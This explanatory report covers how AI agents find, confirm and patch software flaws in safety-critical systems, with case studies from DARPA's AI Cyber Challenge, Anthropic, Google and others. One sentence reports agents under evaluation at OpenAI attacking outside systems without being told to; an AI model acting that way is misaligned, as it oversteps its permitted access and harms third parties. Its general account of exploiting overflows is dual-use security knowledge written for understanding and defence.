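# AI discovery of vulnerabilities in safety-critical software, and security standards for frontier AI developers

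## What are software vulnerabilities, and when is software safety-critical?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do what its owner does not allow, such as hand over private files or run a stranger's instructions. Large programs nearly always contain some, including those that switch high-voltage lines, dose chlorine at waterworks and control hospital equipment, where a flaw can lead to an injury as well as a data leak. Finding these flaws used to be the work of a fairly small number of specialists. Since 2024, AI models have taken over parts of that work, and both defenders and attackers of this software now want the strongest models, which are held by the companies that train them.

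The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which keeps the public list of disclosed vulnerabilities, uses a stricter definition. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability (that is, to read data, alter it, or make the system unusable). This definition excludes bugs that have no effect on security but includes insecure factory settings, even when the code works exactly as its programmer intended.

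### From bug to exploit

A buffer overflow is a software vulnerability in which a program writes more data than the memory reserved for it can hold. For example, a controller at a pumping station might accept network messages that begin with the sender's name. The programmer reserved 32 bytes of memory for the name but forgot to check the length of what arrives. For ten years every name fits, so nobody notices the mistake. Then a message arrives with a 200-byte name. The first 32 bytes fill the reserved space, and the other 168 overwrite whatever the program keeps next to it in memory, perhaps a pressure limit or the address of the instruction the processor should run next.

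If a colleague sends the long name by mistake, the controller will probably crash. But the bug is also a vulnerability, because anyone who can reach the controller over the network can send such a name and choose what the extra 168 bytes contain. An exploit is a message in which those bytes are chosen to produce an effect the attacker wants. The simplest exploit only crashes the controller when the attacker chooses. A more sophisticated one replaces the address of the next instruction, so that the processor runs the attacker's code. Getting from the first to the second can take a lot of work, since modern operating systems randomize the layout of memory and many programs contain marker values whose change reveals an overflow. Older industrial devices often lack the computing power for added protections.

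The *Secure by Design Alert* on buffer overflows from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI calls these flaws "unforgivable", because manufacturers have long had good ways to prevent them. The most thorough is to write in a memory-safe language, which does the length check automatically. But rewriting old code takes a lot of work, and a new component written in a safe language doesn't fix the unsafe libraries it runs alongside. In a keynote at the security conference NDSS, Wallach (2026) said that roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in systems such as Chrome and Windows involve memory-safety flaws. That figure is for browsers and desktop computers, and it may not apply to pump controllers.

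### The life of a flaw

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research that has not yet passed peer review, describes how vulnerabilities are usually found and fixed. Someone picks a target, discovers a suspected flaw, and then produces a proof of vulnerability, which is an input or procedure that shows the flaw is real. For the pumping station, that could be a 200-byte name that reliably crashes a controller on a workbench. The finder reports the flaw to the maintainer, the person or group that looks after the code. The maintainer checks the report and ranks it against other work (triage), then writes, tests and releases a fix. The pumps are protected only once their operators install it.

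In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainer about a flaw first and publishes the details after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. Lbath and colleagues point out that this practice is based on the assumption that discovery is scarce, so nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. They cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. Zero-days are vulnerabilities that the software's maker does not yet know about or has had no time to fix. Spread evenly over the year, that rate is about 1.4% per 90 days. If AI search raised the yearly rate tenfold, to 57%, the 90-day rate would be about 14%, and the delay before publication would be much harder to justify.

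Releasing a fix does not end the danger either. In one study that the survey cites, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability fully. Anyone can also compare the old version with the new one to work out what was wrong. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, reports in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that attackers have automated this comparison. Operators who have not yet installed the fix are then at greater risk than before its release.

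At some point the flaw usually gets a CVE record, which contains a unique number, a description and references. An organization authorized to assign these numbers, often the product's maker, writes the record. Under the previous edition of the rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), that organization should assign a number whether or not a fix exists, and products that are vulnerable because they share the same code get the same number.

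The flaw also receives a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where 7 or above is high and 9 or above is critical. The score starts from base metrics, such as how an attacker reaches the flaw and how much damage follows. FIRST (2023), the non-profit that owns CVSS, specifies that the calculation uses worst-case values for threats and local conditions until a user enters more accurate ones. The published score therefore describes the flaw but not how dangerous it is at a given site.

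CVSS 4.0 added safety metrics for industrial systems, SecurityWeek reported. Some are environmental metrics, which affect the score only when someone fills them in for a particular site. The others are supplemental metrics, which do not affect the score. A flaw that could hurt someone can therefore have the same published score as one that could not.

Until April 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to add scores and lists of affected products to all of these records in its National Vulnerability Database. It now does so for only some of them. NIST attributed the change to a 263% rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). SecurityWeek reported that NIST also no longer supplies its own score when the assigning organization has given one. That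 organization is often the software's maker, so some makers now rate their own flaws without a separate score from NIST.

### How people found flaws before language models

The oldest method of finding vulnerabilities is expert review. A person reads the code, or the machine instructions if the code is secret, and asks what an attacker could do with it. A good reviewer notices logic mistakes that no tool has a rule for, such as one command among two hundred that skips the password check. But reviewing code by hand is slow. Madugula says in *Finding Vulnerabilities at Scale*, an article about C programs with millions of lines, that manual auditing can cover only a fraction of the reachable code in any one cycle.

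Static analysis hands the reading to a program, which examines the code without running it and flags suspicious patterns, for instance a copy with no length check. It gets through far more code than a person can. It also produces false alarms, and somebody has to look at each one. And it misses things. Madugula's example is a copying function that is harmless or dangerous depending on how much memory its callers reserved, which the function's own code does not reveal. (Madugula was presenting an AI-assisted system built by SonicWall, the security company that published the article, and so had a reason to dwell on the weak points of older tools.)

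Fuzzing instead runs the program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs until something breaks. A fuzzer would probably catch the pumping station's overflow in an afternoon, because sooner or later it would send a long name. Fuzzing does badly with code that its inputs never reach, such as anything behind a login or a checksum. It also does badly with flaws that cause no crash, such as the skipped password check, where the program runs normally but lets in the wrong person. Testers can catch more flaws by adding memory checkers, tools that report an out-of-bounds access even when the program would have kept running. CISA recommends these tools but warns that they detect many but not all memory faults, and only where the tests exercise enough of the code.

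Fuzzers and static analyzers both report large numbers of possible flaws, many of them false alarms, so human experts still had to triage the reports, prove which flaws were real and fix them. This made thorough checking expensive. CERT-EU argues that many vendors skimped on it for decades, leaving a large stock of flaws undiscovered because nobody had paid to look for them. Wallach's slide on memory safety puts the words "We've tried everything!" beside a list of twelve countermeasures, including fuzzing and static analysis.

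### When a failure can injure someone

Software is safety-critical if its failure can injure people or damage equipment or the environment. Examples include the software in the protective relays that disconnect a power line when it short-circuits, and in the controllers for a waterworks' pumps and chemical dosing. An infusion pump's software sets how much of a drug enters a patient's vein. Software also helps control a car's brakes and steering, and the control surfaces on an airliner's wings and tail. Whether software is safety-critical depends as much on its use as on its code. For example, a database that holds a company's lunch orders is not safety-critical, but it would be if a doctor relied on it for a patient's allergies.

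Much of this software runs on operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical processes. A widely used example is the programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors. Hazardous plants often add a separate safety system. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes the common type, in which sensors, logic and actuators bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit.

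Engineers use "safety" for protection against accidents, such as worn parts, lightning or a tired operator, and "security" for protection against adversaries, people who are trying to cause the failure. The two call for different reasoning. Suppose a controller fails on one occasion in a thousand, and a plant installs two for redundancy. If the failures are independent, both fail together on one occasion in a million, which may be good enough. But an attacker who knows a flaw in the controllers' software can make both fail by sending them the same message, so the one-in-a-million estimate no longer applies. NIST likewise warns that the redundancy built into utilities' large control networks may not be enough against a malicious attack. Operating history has a similar limit. Ten years without a failure are decent evidence about wear, but almost none about how the software will handle an input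 nobody has sent yet, such as a 200-byte name.

Security and safety can also conflict. Locking an account after three wrong passwords is sensible at a bank but could be disastrous on a console that an operator needs to stop a runaway reaction. NIST's guide states that any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable. Plants traditionally followed the safety principle of keeping the safety system physically separate from ordinary control. For convenience, some modern products let the two communicate or combine them in one device, which may give an intruder in the control system a path to the equipment meant to catch failures.

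### How ordinary flaws get in, and why they stay

Early industrial systems had little in common with office computers. They sat on isolated networks and ran their makers' own protocols on special hardware. According to NIST's guide, cheap standard networking and operating systems have been replacing this technology, partly because companies wanted remote access and a connection to their business systems. This change also brought the flaws of ordinary computing into industrial systems.

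Vulnerabilities can also enter safety-critical software through shared libraries, which are ready-made code for common tasks. Few makers write their own library if a free one exists. Agarwal's *AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery* describes two such libraries. DCMTK is a toolkit for medical images used in hospital imaging systems, and libIEC61850 handles control and protection messages inside electrical substations. A mistake in the shared part of such a library can appear in every product that contains it. The hospital or utility that bought the product may never have heard of the library, so it may not realize that an advisory naming only the library applies to its product.

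A repair takes longer to reach installed products than the flaw did. According to Agarwal, the library's maintainers first publish a release, which the product's maker builds into a new version and puts through conformance or safety tests. The operator then waits for a maintenance window and sometimes for a technician's visit. Most hospitals and utilities cannot shorten this process by rebuilding the product themselves.

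Updates to industrial systems are often delayed because many processes run continuously, and NIST notes that operators must often schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Even a five-minute restart can stop production. Both the vendor and the operator also need to test the update thoroughly, and some systems need formal revalidation afterwards. Aircraft makers face stricter requirements, because they must show that changed software still meets the certification rules. Sometimes only one vendor can service the equipment, and an operator who installs another company's security product without that vendor's approval can lose support.

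Age makes all of this worse. NIST estimates that office hardware lasts three to five years and operational technology 10 to 15, sometimes longer, so a working controller may run on an operating system that no longer receives patches. Some of this equipment is also at sites that take a long drive to reach. CERT-EU puts the typical patch cycle in ordinary enterprises at 30 to 60 days and considers even that too slow. A plant manager may still be right to postpone an update, because a bad update to a safety-critical system can itself hurt someone.

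### Models, agents and the companies behind them

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text, including computer code, by training on very large amounts of it. The model stores what it has learned as numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, which makes the model open-weight, while others keep them and sell access. A model on its own only produces output, but it becomes an agent when it can plan steps, use tools such as a terminal and act on the results. Lbath and colleagues use "agent" only for systems that plan and run a task themselves, even if a person prepares the target. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, divides the work and checks the output. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is a company that trains some of the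 most capable models of its time. A deployer makes a model, or a product based on one, available to users, and is often also the developer.

This raises two questions. The first is what AI can do to safety-critical software, both in the hands of attackers and in the hands of the people who maintain it. *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026), from the US research institute RAND, argues that the combination of aging software and fast-improving models creates acute risk, and that the same models can serve defence if policymakers organize for it. The second question is what security the developers of these models owe the public: how well they must guard the weights, how they keep agents inside the systems they have been given, and whom they allow to use the strongest capabilities. A model that can find an overflow in a pump controller can also find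 it for a thief who has copied the weights. How much protection is reasonable therefore depends on how good the models are at finding such flaws.

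## How does an AI model find a vulnerability and show that it is real?

When a language model reads a function and reports a buffer overflow, that report still needs to be tested. An agent can test it by running the program. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, describes this work as a loop in which the agent acts, studies the result and chooses its next action, often many times before it reports anything.

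### From source code to a confirmed flaw

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole procedure Anthropic used to search for zero-days with one of its strongest models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in impressive results, but the procedure is simple and other groups use similar ones.

The harness first starts a container, an environment with no connection to the internet or other systems, which holds the program's source code and a working copy of the program. The next step is to map where outside data enters the program. At the pumping station, that would be the code that reads network messages and the code that accepts uploaded settings. The code that draws the status screen matters less. In Anthropic's procedure, the model rates every file from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file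 that reads raw data from the internet or checks logins gets a 5. The agents start with the highest-rated files, and each takes a different one because hundreds of agents might otherwise report the same flaw.

Suppose one agent gets the file that reads the controller's messages. It notices that the code copies the sender's name into a 32-byte space and hypothesizes that a longer name would overflow it. It then traces the data flow by following the name back from the copy to where it enters the program, looking for a length check on the way. If a function three calls earlier cuts every name to 20 bytes, there is no flaw. The agent can open and read that function, but it can also misread it.

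The agent then builds the program and sends it a long name. If the result is unclear, it can add debugging output and try again. Many systems run the test under a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer, which also catches overflows that would not have crashed the program. Carlini and colleagues had earlier reported 112 bugs to Firefox's developers that an older model had found with this kind of check, and all of them proved real.

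A memory checker can show only whether the fault occurred in the test. If the agent called an internal function with a value that the real product can never pass to it, the crash is real but no attacker can cause it. Each checker also detects only certain kinds of fault. In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied a contest between automated systems. One planted flaw was an arithmetic overflow that AddressSanitizer does not detect. Several teams had included the right checker, but only one handled the flaw correctly. Another flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tried each input once discarded a valid proof.

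This kind of checker doesn't exist for logic flaws, such as a command that skips the password check. An agent can send the command without a password and record that the controller obeyed, but someone still has to know that the designer didn't intend this. Carlini and colleagues reported that their model was good at telling intended from actual behaviour, but acknowledged that their near-perfect check on its reports doesn't work for logic flaws.

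The next step is to remove duplicates, since many inputs can trigger the same flaw. Most systems compare stack traces, which list the functions that were active when the program crashed. Systems can easily miss duplicates or mistake separate flaws for the same one. One system in the contest submitted more than 1,200 proofs for a single planted flaw. Others merged five separate overflows into one because all five were in the same large function and differed only by line number.

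Finally, Anthropic's harness gives each report to another agent and asks it whether the flaw is real and interesting. This removes mistaken reports and correct reports of flaws that would affect almost nobody. Human specialists then check the most severe findings before they are sent to the maintainer.

### How much a second check helps

Precision is the share of reported findings that prove to be real, and it depends heavily on how rare flaws are. Suppose 20 of a program's 10,000 functions are flawed, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,980. It produces 16 true reports and about 100 false ones, so its precision is about 14%.

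Adding a check that passes 90% of the true reports and 2% of the false ones leaves about 14 true reports and 2 false ones, which raises precision to about 88%. The check also discards one or two reports of real flaws, so the two steps together find 72% of the flawed functions, down from 80% without the check.

| Invented example | True reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 16 | 99.8 | 14% |
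| Detector, then a check that passes 2% of false reports | 14.4 | 2.0 | 88% |
| Detector, then a check that passes 10% of false reports | 14.4 | 10.0 | 59% |
| As in the second row, but with only 2 flawed functions | 1.4 | 2.0 | 42% |

The result depends a lot on how well the check rejects false reports. A second model may well misread the code in the same way as the first, particularly if they are the same model, as in Anthropic's procedure. A crash under a memory checker is better evidence because it doesn't depend on any model's reading. Thoroughly audited code is harder, as the last row shows, because it has fewer real flaws left but just as many chances for a false alarm. Precision varies about as widely in practice. Lbath and colleagues found that the share of reports confirmed ranged from about 5% for the file-transfer tool curl in 2025 to 97% for the encryption library wolfSSL.

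### Searching for variants of a known flaw

In variant search, an agent can start from a past flaw or a recent code change and look for similar mistakes elsewhere. Programmers often repeat a misunderstanding, and a fix may cover only the place where someone noticed the problem. Google Project Zero (2024) argued that this task suited the language models of the time better than open-ended research, because the starting point removes much of the ambiguity.

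Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for zero-days, and Google DeepMind built an agent called Big Sleep and tried it on SQLite, a widely used database engine. They collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones by hand, and gave the agent each remaining change with the programmer's description of it. The agent had to look for related problems still in the current code.

In the successful run, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent first suspected functions that the change had modified. It adapted a test that came with the change, but the test needed an extension that this copy of SQLite lacked. So the agent searched the code for a built-in feature that would reach the same functions and wrote a database query that used it. After more work, a query crashed the program, though in a different function from the one the agent had first suspected.

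SQLite numbers columns from 0 upwards, but it also uses -1 to mean the row's own identifier. The flaw was that one function did not allow for -1, so it wrote just before the start of a small array. In the agent's copy, a debugging check stopped the program at that point. Versions built for release leave out such checks, so the write would have corrupted memory. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw in October 2024, on the day they received the report and before it reached an official release.

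Fuzzing had missed the flaw. One existing setup left out the affected extension, and another contained an older version of the function. Project Zero then ran a fuzzer on the right program, with the relevant keywords among its starting inputs, but it had not found the flaw after 150 CPU-hours. The team still thought that a fuzzer built specially for its target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep, though that judgement was about a 2024 model.

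Variant search is good for finding mistakes that recur, such as mishandling a special value that dozens of functions must account for. It needs past fixes to start from, so it has little to learn from in a controller's code that nobody has audited or changed for ten years, and it may never find a flaw unlike any earlier one. The agent can also drift away from its starting point, which happened to help with SQLite. Project Zero did not report how many runs found nothing.

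### Models combined with fuzzing: the AI Cyber Challenge

Fuzzing takes little compute per attempt, but it generates inputs without regard to their meaning. A model can infer from the code what a valid input looks like, but each attempt takes far more compute. Most entrants in the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, combined fuzzing with AI models. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025.

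The finalists' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, they had no internet access beyond approved commercial AI models and what they needed to build their software. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on models. The organizers planted 63 flaws in real open-source projects written in C and Java, most of them based on historical vulnerabilities. Some tasks covered a whole project, and others covered only a set of recent changes. A patch earned more points than a proof of vulnerability because it saves a developer more work. Wrong submissions reduced a team's score.

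| Team | System | Approach | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Atlantis | Many independent search modules that share inputs; eight patching agents | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | Buttercup | Fixed workflow, with mid-priced models where older tools fall short | 219.4 |
| Theori | RoboDuck | Agents that propose, filter and prove suspected flaws | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | 23 separate model-driven strategies alongside plain fuzzing | 153.7 |
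| Shellphish | Artiphishell | 53 components covering nearly every known technique | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | Mainly traditional fuzzing; models supply starting inputs | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | Fuzzing plus several models, in parallel or as fallbacks | 9.6 |

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the competing systems found 22 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%) (DARPA, 2024). Tasks in the final cost an average of about $152, and patches took an average of 45 minutes. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18 of these and 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12.

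Seven systems together made the 54 discoveries, and many of the flaws were fairly easy to find. When Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the same projects without a model, it found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow stricter formats. The models were most useful for finding the flaws that fuzzing missed. Six of the systems together found 22 of these, and each found between 7 and 16. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks about recent changes, which narrow down where a model has to look.

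Models mostly helped fuzzers by writing better inputs. If a program accepts only correctly compressed data, it immediately rejects almost every randomly changed file. A model can read the decompression code and write a short script that generates valid files, which the fuzzer then varies. When a fuzzer reached a suspicious line without triggering the fault, some systems passed its input to an agent, which tried to trigger it.

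None of the systems found certain planted flaws. A few of these were behind several steps of encryption, where a model's small mistakes add up. In one PDF program, an easily triggered endless loop kept stopping the fuzzer before it could reach deeper flaws. Other failures had little to do with finding vulnerabilities. One project took up about a terabyte of disk space when built for fuzzing, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this stopped two of the leading systems partway through the final. They attribute most of the gap in scores to stability.

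The final also provides less evidence about safety-critical software than its choice of projects might suggest. DARPA's organizers picked code that matters to infrastructure and healthcare, but they planted no flaws in the medical-imaging projects dcm4che and Dicoogle. They did not score FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices, or lwIP, a network library for them, because neither entry had a fuzzing target (the small program that feeds a fuzzer's inputs to the code).

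### Agents that choose their own route

Anthropic gave its agents a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked them to find a vulnerability, with no past flaw or fuzzer to guide them. Each agent decided what to read and test, both in its own file and beyond it. This freedom suits the search for flaws that depend on assumptions in different parts of a program.

Carlini and colleagues give an example from FFmpeg, a video library that people have fuzzed for years. When FFmpeg decodes a video frame, it keeps a table of which section of the picture each block belongs to. The table can hold numbers up to 65,535 and uses that highest number to mean "no section", but the counter that numbers the sections has no upper limit. If a frame has enough sections, a real section gets the number that means "no section", and the program writes outside its memory. The flaw had been exploitable in principle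 since 2010. Ordinary videos use only a handful of sections per frame, so a fuzzer that varies them is very unlikely to trigger the flaw, but someone reading the code can work it out by noticing that the counter can exceed the table's limit. Anthropic rated the flaw below critical and thought a working attack would be difficult to build.

Nobody knows in advance which run of a free-running agent will succeed, so a team has to pay for many runs. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, though the run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50. Agents can also spend their time on trivial bugs, and for logic flaws they may produce convincing reports that no tool can check.

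The software in many industrial devices comes without source code. For programs like this, Anthropic first had the model reconstruct plausible source code from the machine instructions. Agents then searched the reconstruction for vulnerabilities and checked their findings against the original program. Carlini and colleagues reported flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, but none of the flaws had a public fix in April 2026, so outsiders could not check the claims at the time.

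Free-running designs do not require a restricted model. CERT-EU built one from publicly available models, with a separate agent for each kind of vulnerability and a store of findings that all the agents shared. The agents could also interact with a running application, which helps them find flaws that appear only after a series of actions.

### Writing a patch and testing it

Once there is a proof of vulnerability, an agent can try to write a fix. The finalists in DARPA's contest all used some form of the same loop. The system may first work out the root cause, then it changes the code and tests the result. If a test fails, it passes the error back to the model and tries again. *PatchIsland* (2026) lists the usual tests: the patched program must compile, the proof must no longer trigger the flaw, and the program's existing tests must still pass. *PatchIsland* calls a patch that passes these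 tests "plausible", since it may still be wrong.

Suppose an agent fixes the pumping station's overflow by rejecting every name longer than 20 bytes. This blocks the 200-byte name, and the old tests pass because they all use short names. But an operator whose console has a 25-byte name can no longer send commands to the pumps. Another patch might add a correct length check to this function but not to a second one that copies the same name.

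*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a real case from the programming language PHP. Its range function, which produces a list of values, crashed when its two inputs were a number and an empty list. One possible patch adds a check where the crash occurred and returns an error unless both inputs are text. The developers' patch also accepts a number paired with a number written as text, as PHP is supposed to. Both patches stop the crash and pass all the old tests, but the first fails a new test that the developers wrote along with their fix.

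Le and colleagues collected 112 historical bugs with such developers' tests. Agents often stopped the original crash but passed the developers' tests much less often, and newer models did only slightly better. The controlled experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.0, a 2025 model, so current models may do better. A patch may also fail a developers' test because it makes a different but defensible choice. The scores also depended on the setup. Telling agents how to build and test a project noticeably raised their success at stopping crashes in C and C++, and some agents found the real fix on the web.

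Human review gives a better idea of how many plausible patches are wrong. Two experts checked patches that had passed every automatic test and were meant to fix flaws planted for DARPA's contest. Zhang and colleagues report that 20 of 53 patches (38%) from Claude Code, a general coding agent, were wrong, as were 26 of 57 (46%) from a simpler agent. Some patches put a fixed limit on an endless loop without removing its cause. One produced the wrong colours at the edges of images, and another stopped a crash but introduced a memory leak. Among the more accurate competition systems, 16% to 21% of patches were wrong. These systems typically tested a patch against several proofs, fuzzed the patched program, or had a model review the change.

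A stricter test is to attack the patch. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a system that attacks each accepted patch and requires the next one to stop every bypass found so far. Across 101 known vulnerabilities, its attacking agent got around an accepted patch in 41% of runs. The extra rounds improved the final patches, but the paper does not claim that they are complete. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) explains that tests replay particular inputs, so a patch can pass them while the defect is still reachable along another path. An expert who works out the cause can usually tell whether the defect remains, but this is slow.

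Sometimes the test itself is at fault. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) sensibly requires the proof to work before the patch, fail after it, and work again once the patch is removed. All 23 patches in its trial passed, but the researchers relied on the agent's own transcript of the results and did not rerun the tests. The problem is older than language models. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a rerun of archived patches from GenProg, an early repair program. Some had passed the tests despite breaking functions, and in the PHP experiments the patched program was itself used to check the test results.

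Developers now use automated patching on real projects. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced CodeMender, an agent that fixes new flaws and rewrites existing code to remove whole classes of them. In its first six months, it contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some with as many as 4.5 million lines. This figure doesn't show what share of CodeMender's patches were correct. TechRadar's *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities* reported that CodeMender tests its patches before a person reviews them. Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced in *From finding to fixing* that Google was combining it with OSS-Fuzz, its fuzzing service for open-source software, to spare maintainers some of the work of writing fixes.

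OpenAI's Defense Factory, a patching pipeline for selected partners, probably has the lowest published failure rate. Lbath and colleagues report that 0.53% of its fixes were later rolled back. That is encouraging, but people usually roll back a patch because it has visibly broken something. A patch that leaves a second way to reach the flaw doesn't visibly break anything, so it can stay in place until someone finds that second way.

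## How reliably do current models find flaws in real software?

Most published figures on AI vulnerability discovery come from companies that sell the models or the tools around them, and these companies variously count suspected flaws, CVE records or points on a test. In a November 2026 preprint, Lbath and colleagues, of NIST, Université Grenoble Alpes and the University of Maryland, try to put the claims on a common scale. They rate each claim by how much work a person still had to do, how often the results were right, how good the evidence is and who could use the system.

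### Rating autonomy and correctness

The autonomy scale follows the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars, where each level depends on what the driver still has to do.

| Level | What the system does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | The whole search |
| A1 | Gives advice | Every action |
| A2 | Carries out specific steps | Specifies the steps |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole search | Prepares each target, or helps when the agent gets stuck |
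| A4 | Completes the search on a given target | Chooses the target |
| A5 | Works through many targets over long periods and recovers from its own failures | Nothing, since the system also chooses its targets |

At A2, an engineer at the pumping station might give a model one function at a time and ask whether it checks the length of its input. At A4, she gives an agent the controller's source code and comes back later to a list of flaws. She may then have to check the list, but the level is still A4 because "without human intervention" refers only to the search.

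Correctness on this scale means precision, the share of reported results that the recipient, usually the software's maintainer or an independent reviewer, judges to be right. At C0 most results are wrong, and at C1 most are right. At C2 they are right as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten where nobody has published an expert rate. C3 requires the same precision on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years. A system at C0 gets no credit for autonomy, so an agent that runs all night but is usually wrong does not count as A4.

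The evidence grades are E1, the developer's own report; E2, a report with details that others can check, such as advisories or logs; and E3, confirmation by an independent party. Lbath and colleagues also sort systems into four tiers of access: those available only inside the organization that built them, those available to selected partners or through a sales contact, those available to anyone who signs up, and open-weight models.

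### What agents had achieved by November 2026

Lbath and colleagues found that agents had reached A4 with expert precision (C2) in discovery at all four tiers. In early 2024, models mostly carried out single steps that people had laid out, such as writing a fuzzing target. By May 2025, an agent called RepoAudit could plan a search but still needed some human help. Maintainers confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs it reported.

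AI agents began finding flaws unattended that summer. An agent called XBOW submitted reports through HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform where companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The companies judged 72% of 886 closed reports to be genuine, though XBOW's staff had reviewed the reports before sending them, which probably raised that share. If this case is excluded, the first A4 result dates from August 2025, when 97% of the zero-days reported by a system for Android apps proved genuine.

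Among products available to anyone, the best evidence is for a commercial agent called Aikido Attack, because an outside security firm confirmed 96% of its findings. The evidence for open-weight models is weaker because it comes from one study of a single production codebase. In that study, 94.5% of the reports from DeepSeek V4 Pro with a published harness proved true.

Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model described in the previous section, earned the only C3 rating for correctness, for its work on heavily audited code. A5 has so far appeared only inside the developers' own organizations, where agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked outside systems without being told to. Those agents rated C1 for correctness.

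These ratings describe the best documented system in each tier. They don't show that a typical open-weight model with a quickly built harness would be right nine times in ten.

### How far to trust the ratings

The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and AI agents did much of the scoring. The search found 53,057 sources, and agents read the 1,100 most likely to affect the results in full. The agents had to support each rating with a quotation. A script found 99.6% of the quotations word for word in the sources, but it could not check whether the agents had understood them correctly.

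Two of the authors therefore rated a sample themselves. They agreed with the agents on the autonomy level for only 10 of 16 combinations of task and access tier. They then wrote down their scoring preferences more exactly and had the agents rate everything again, and this time they agreed on 15 of the 16. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the agents were now following the authors' stated preferences and the authors were reviewing ratings they could already see. For 25 of the 128 entries in the final record, no source gave a precision figure, so the authors assigned the correctness category from other evidence.

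The agents that rated the evidence ran on Claude models, which are made by the same company as the system rated highest for discovery in audited code. Nothing in the preprint suggests favouritism, but repeating the scoring with another company's models would be a useful check.

Many of the underlying results also come from developers, and a company has little reason to publish that its agent was right 30% of the time. To test how much their results depend on unsupported claims, Lbath and colleagues left out everything graded E1. This moved the date of the first unattended discovery from June to August 2025 but didn't change the current discovery ratings. Unpublished failures remain a problem, because developers can also choose which checkable results to release.

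### Anthropic's scan of open-source code

The largest published set of checked findings comes from Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported in February that, by Anthropic's own count, Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source libraries. Anthropic then used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had outsiders check part of the output.

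Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports 23,019 candidate flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and of high or critical severity. The model had overrated the severity of the other 493 real flaws, about three in ten of those confirmed.

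Anthropic projected from this that the scan had already turned up nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. The calculation applies the rate among the assessed findings to all 6,202:

6,202 × (1,094 ÷ 1,752) ≈ 3,873

This assumes that the 4,450 unassessed findings were as likely to be real and serious as the 1,752 assessed ones. Anthropic did not say that it picked the 1,752 at random, and reviewers with limited time may well start with the most convincing reports. If only 40% of the unassessed findings were real and serious, the total would be about 2,870, which is still a lot but about a thousand fewer than estimated.

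Later figures cover findings of every severity and include other Claude models. VPNCentral's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws* gives the May totals from Anthropic's public dashboard, counted this way. Anthropic (2026) updated the dashboard on 2 November.

| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
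| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |

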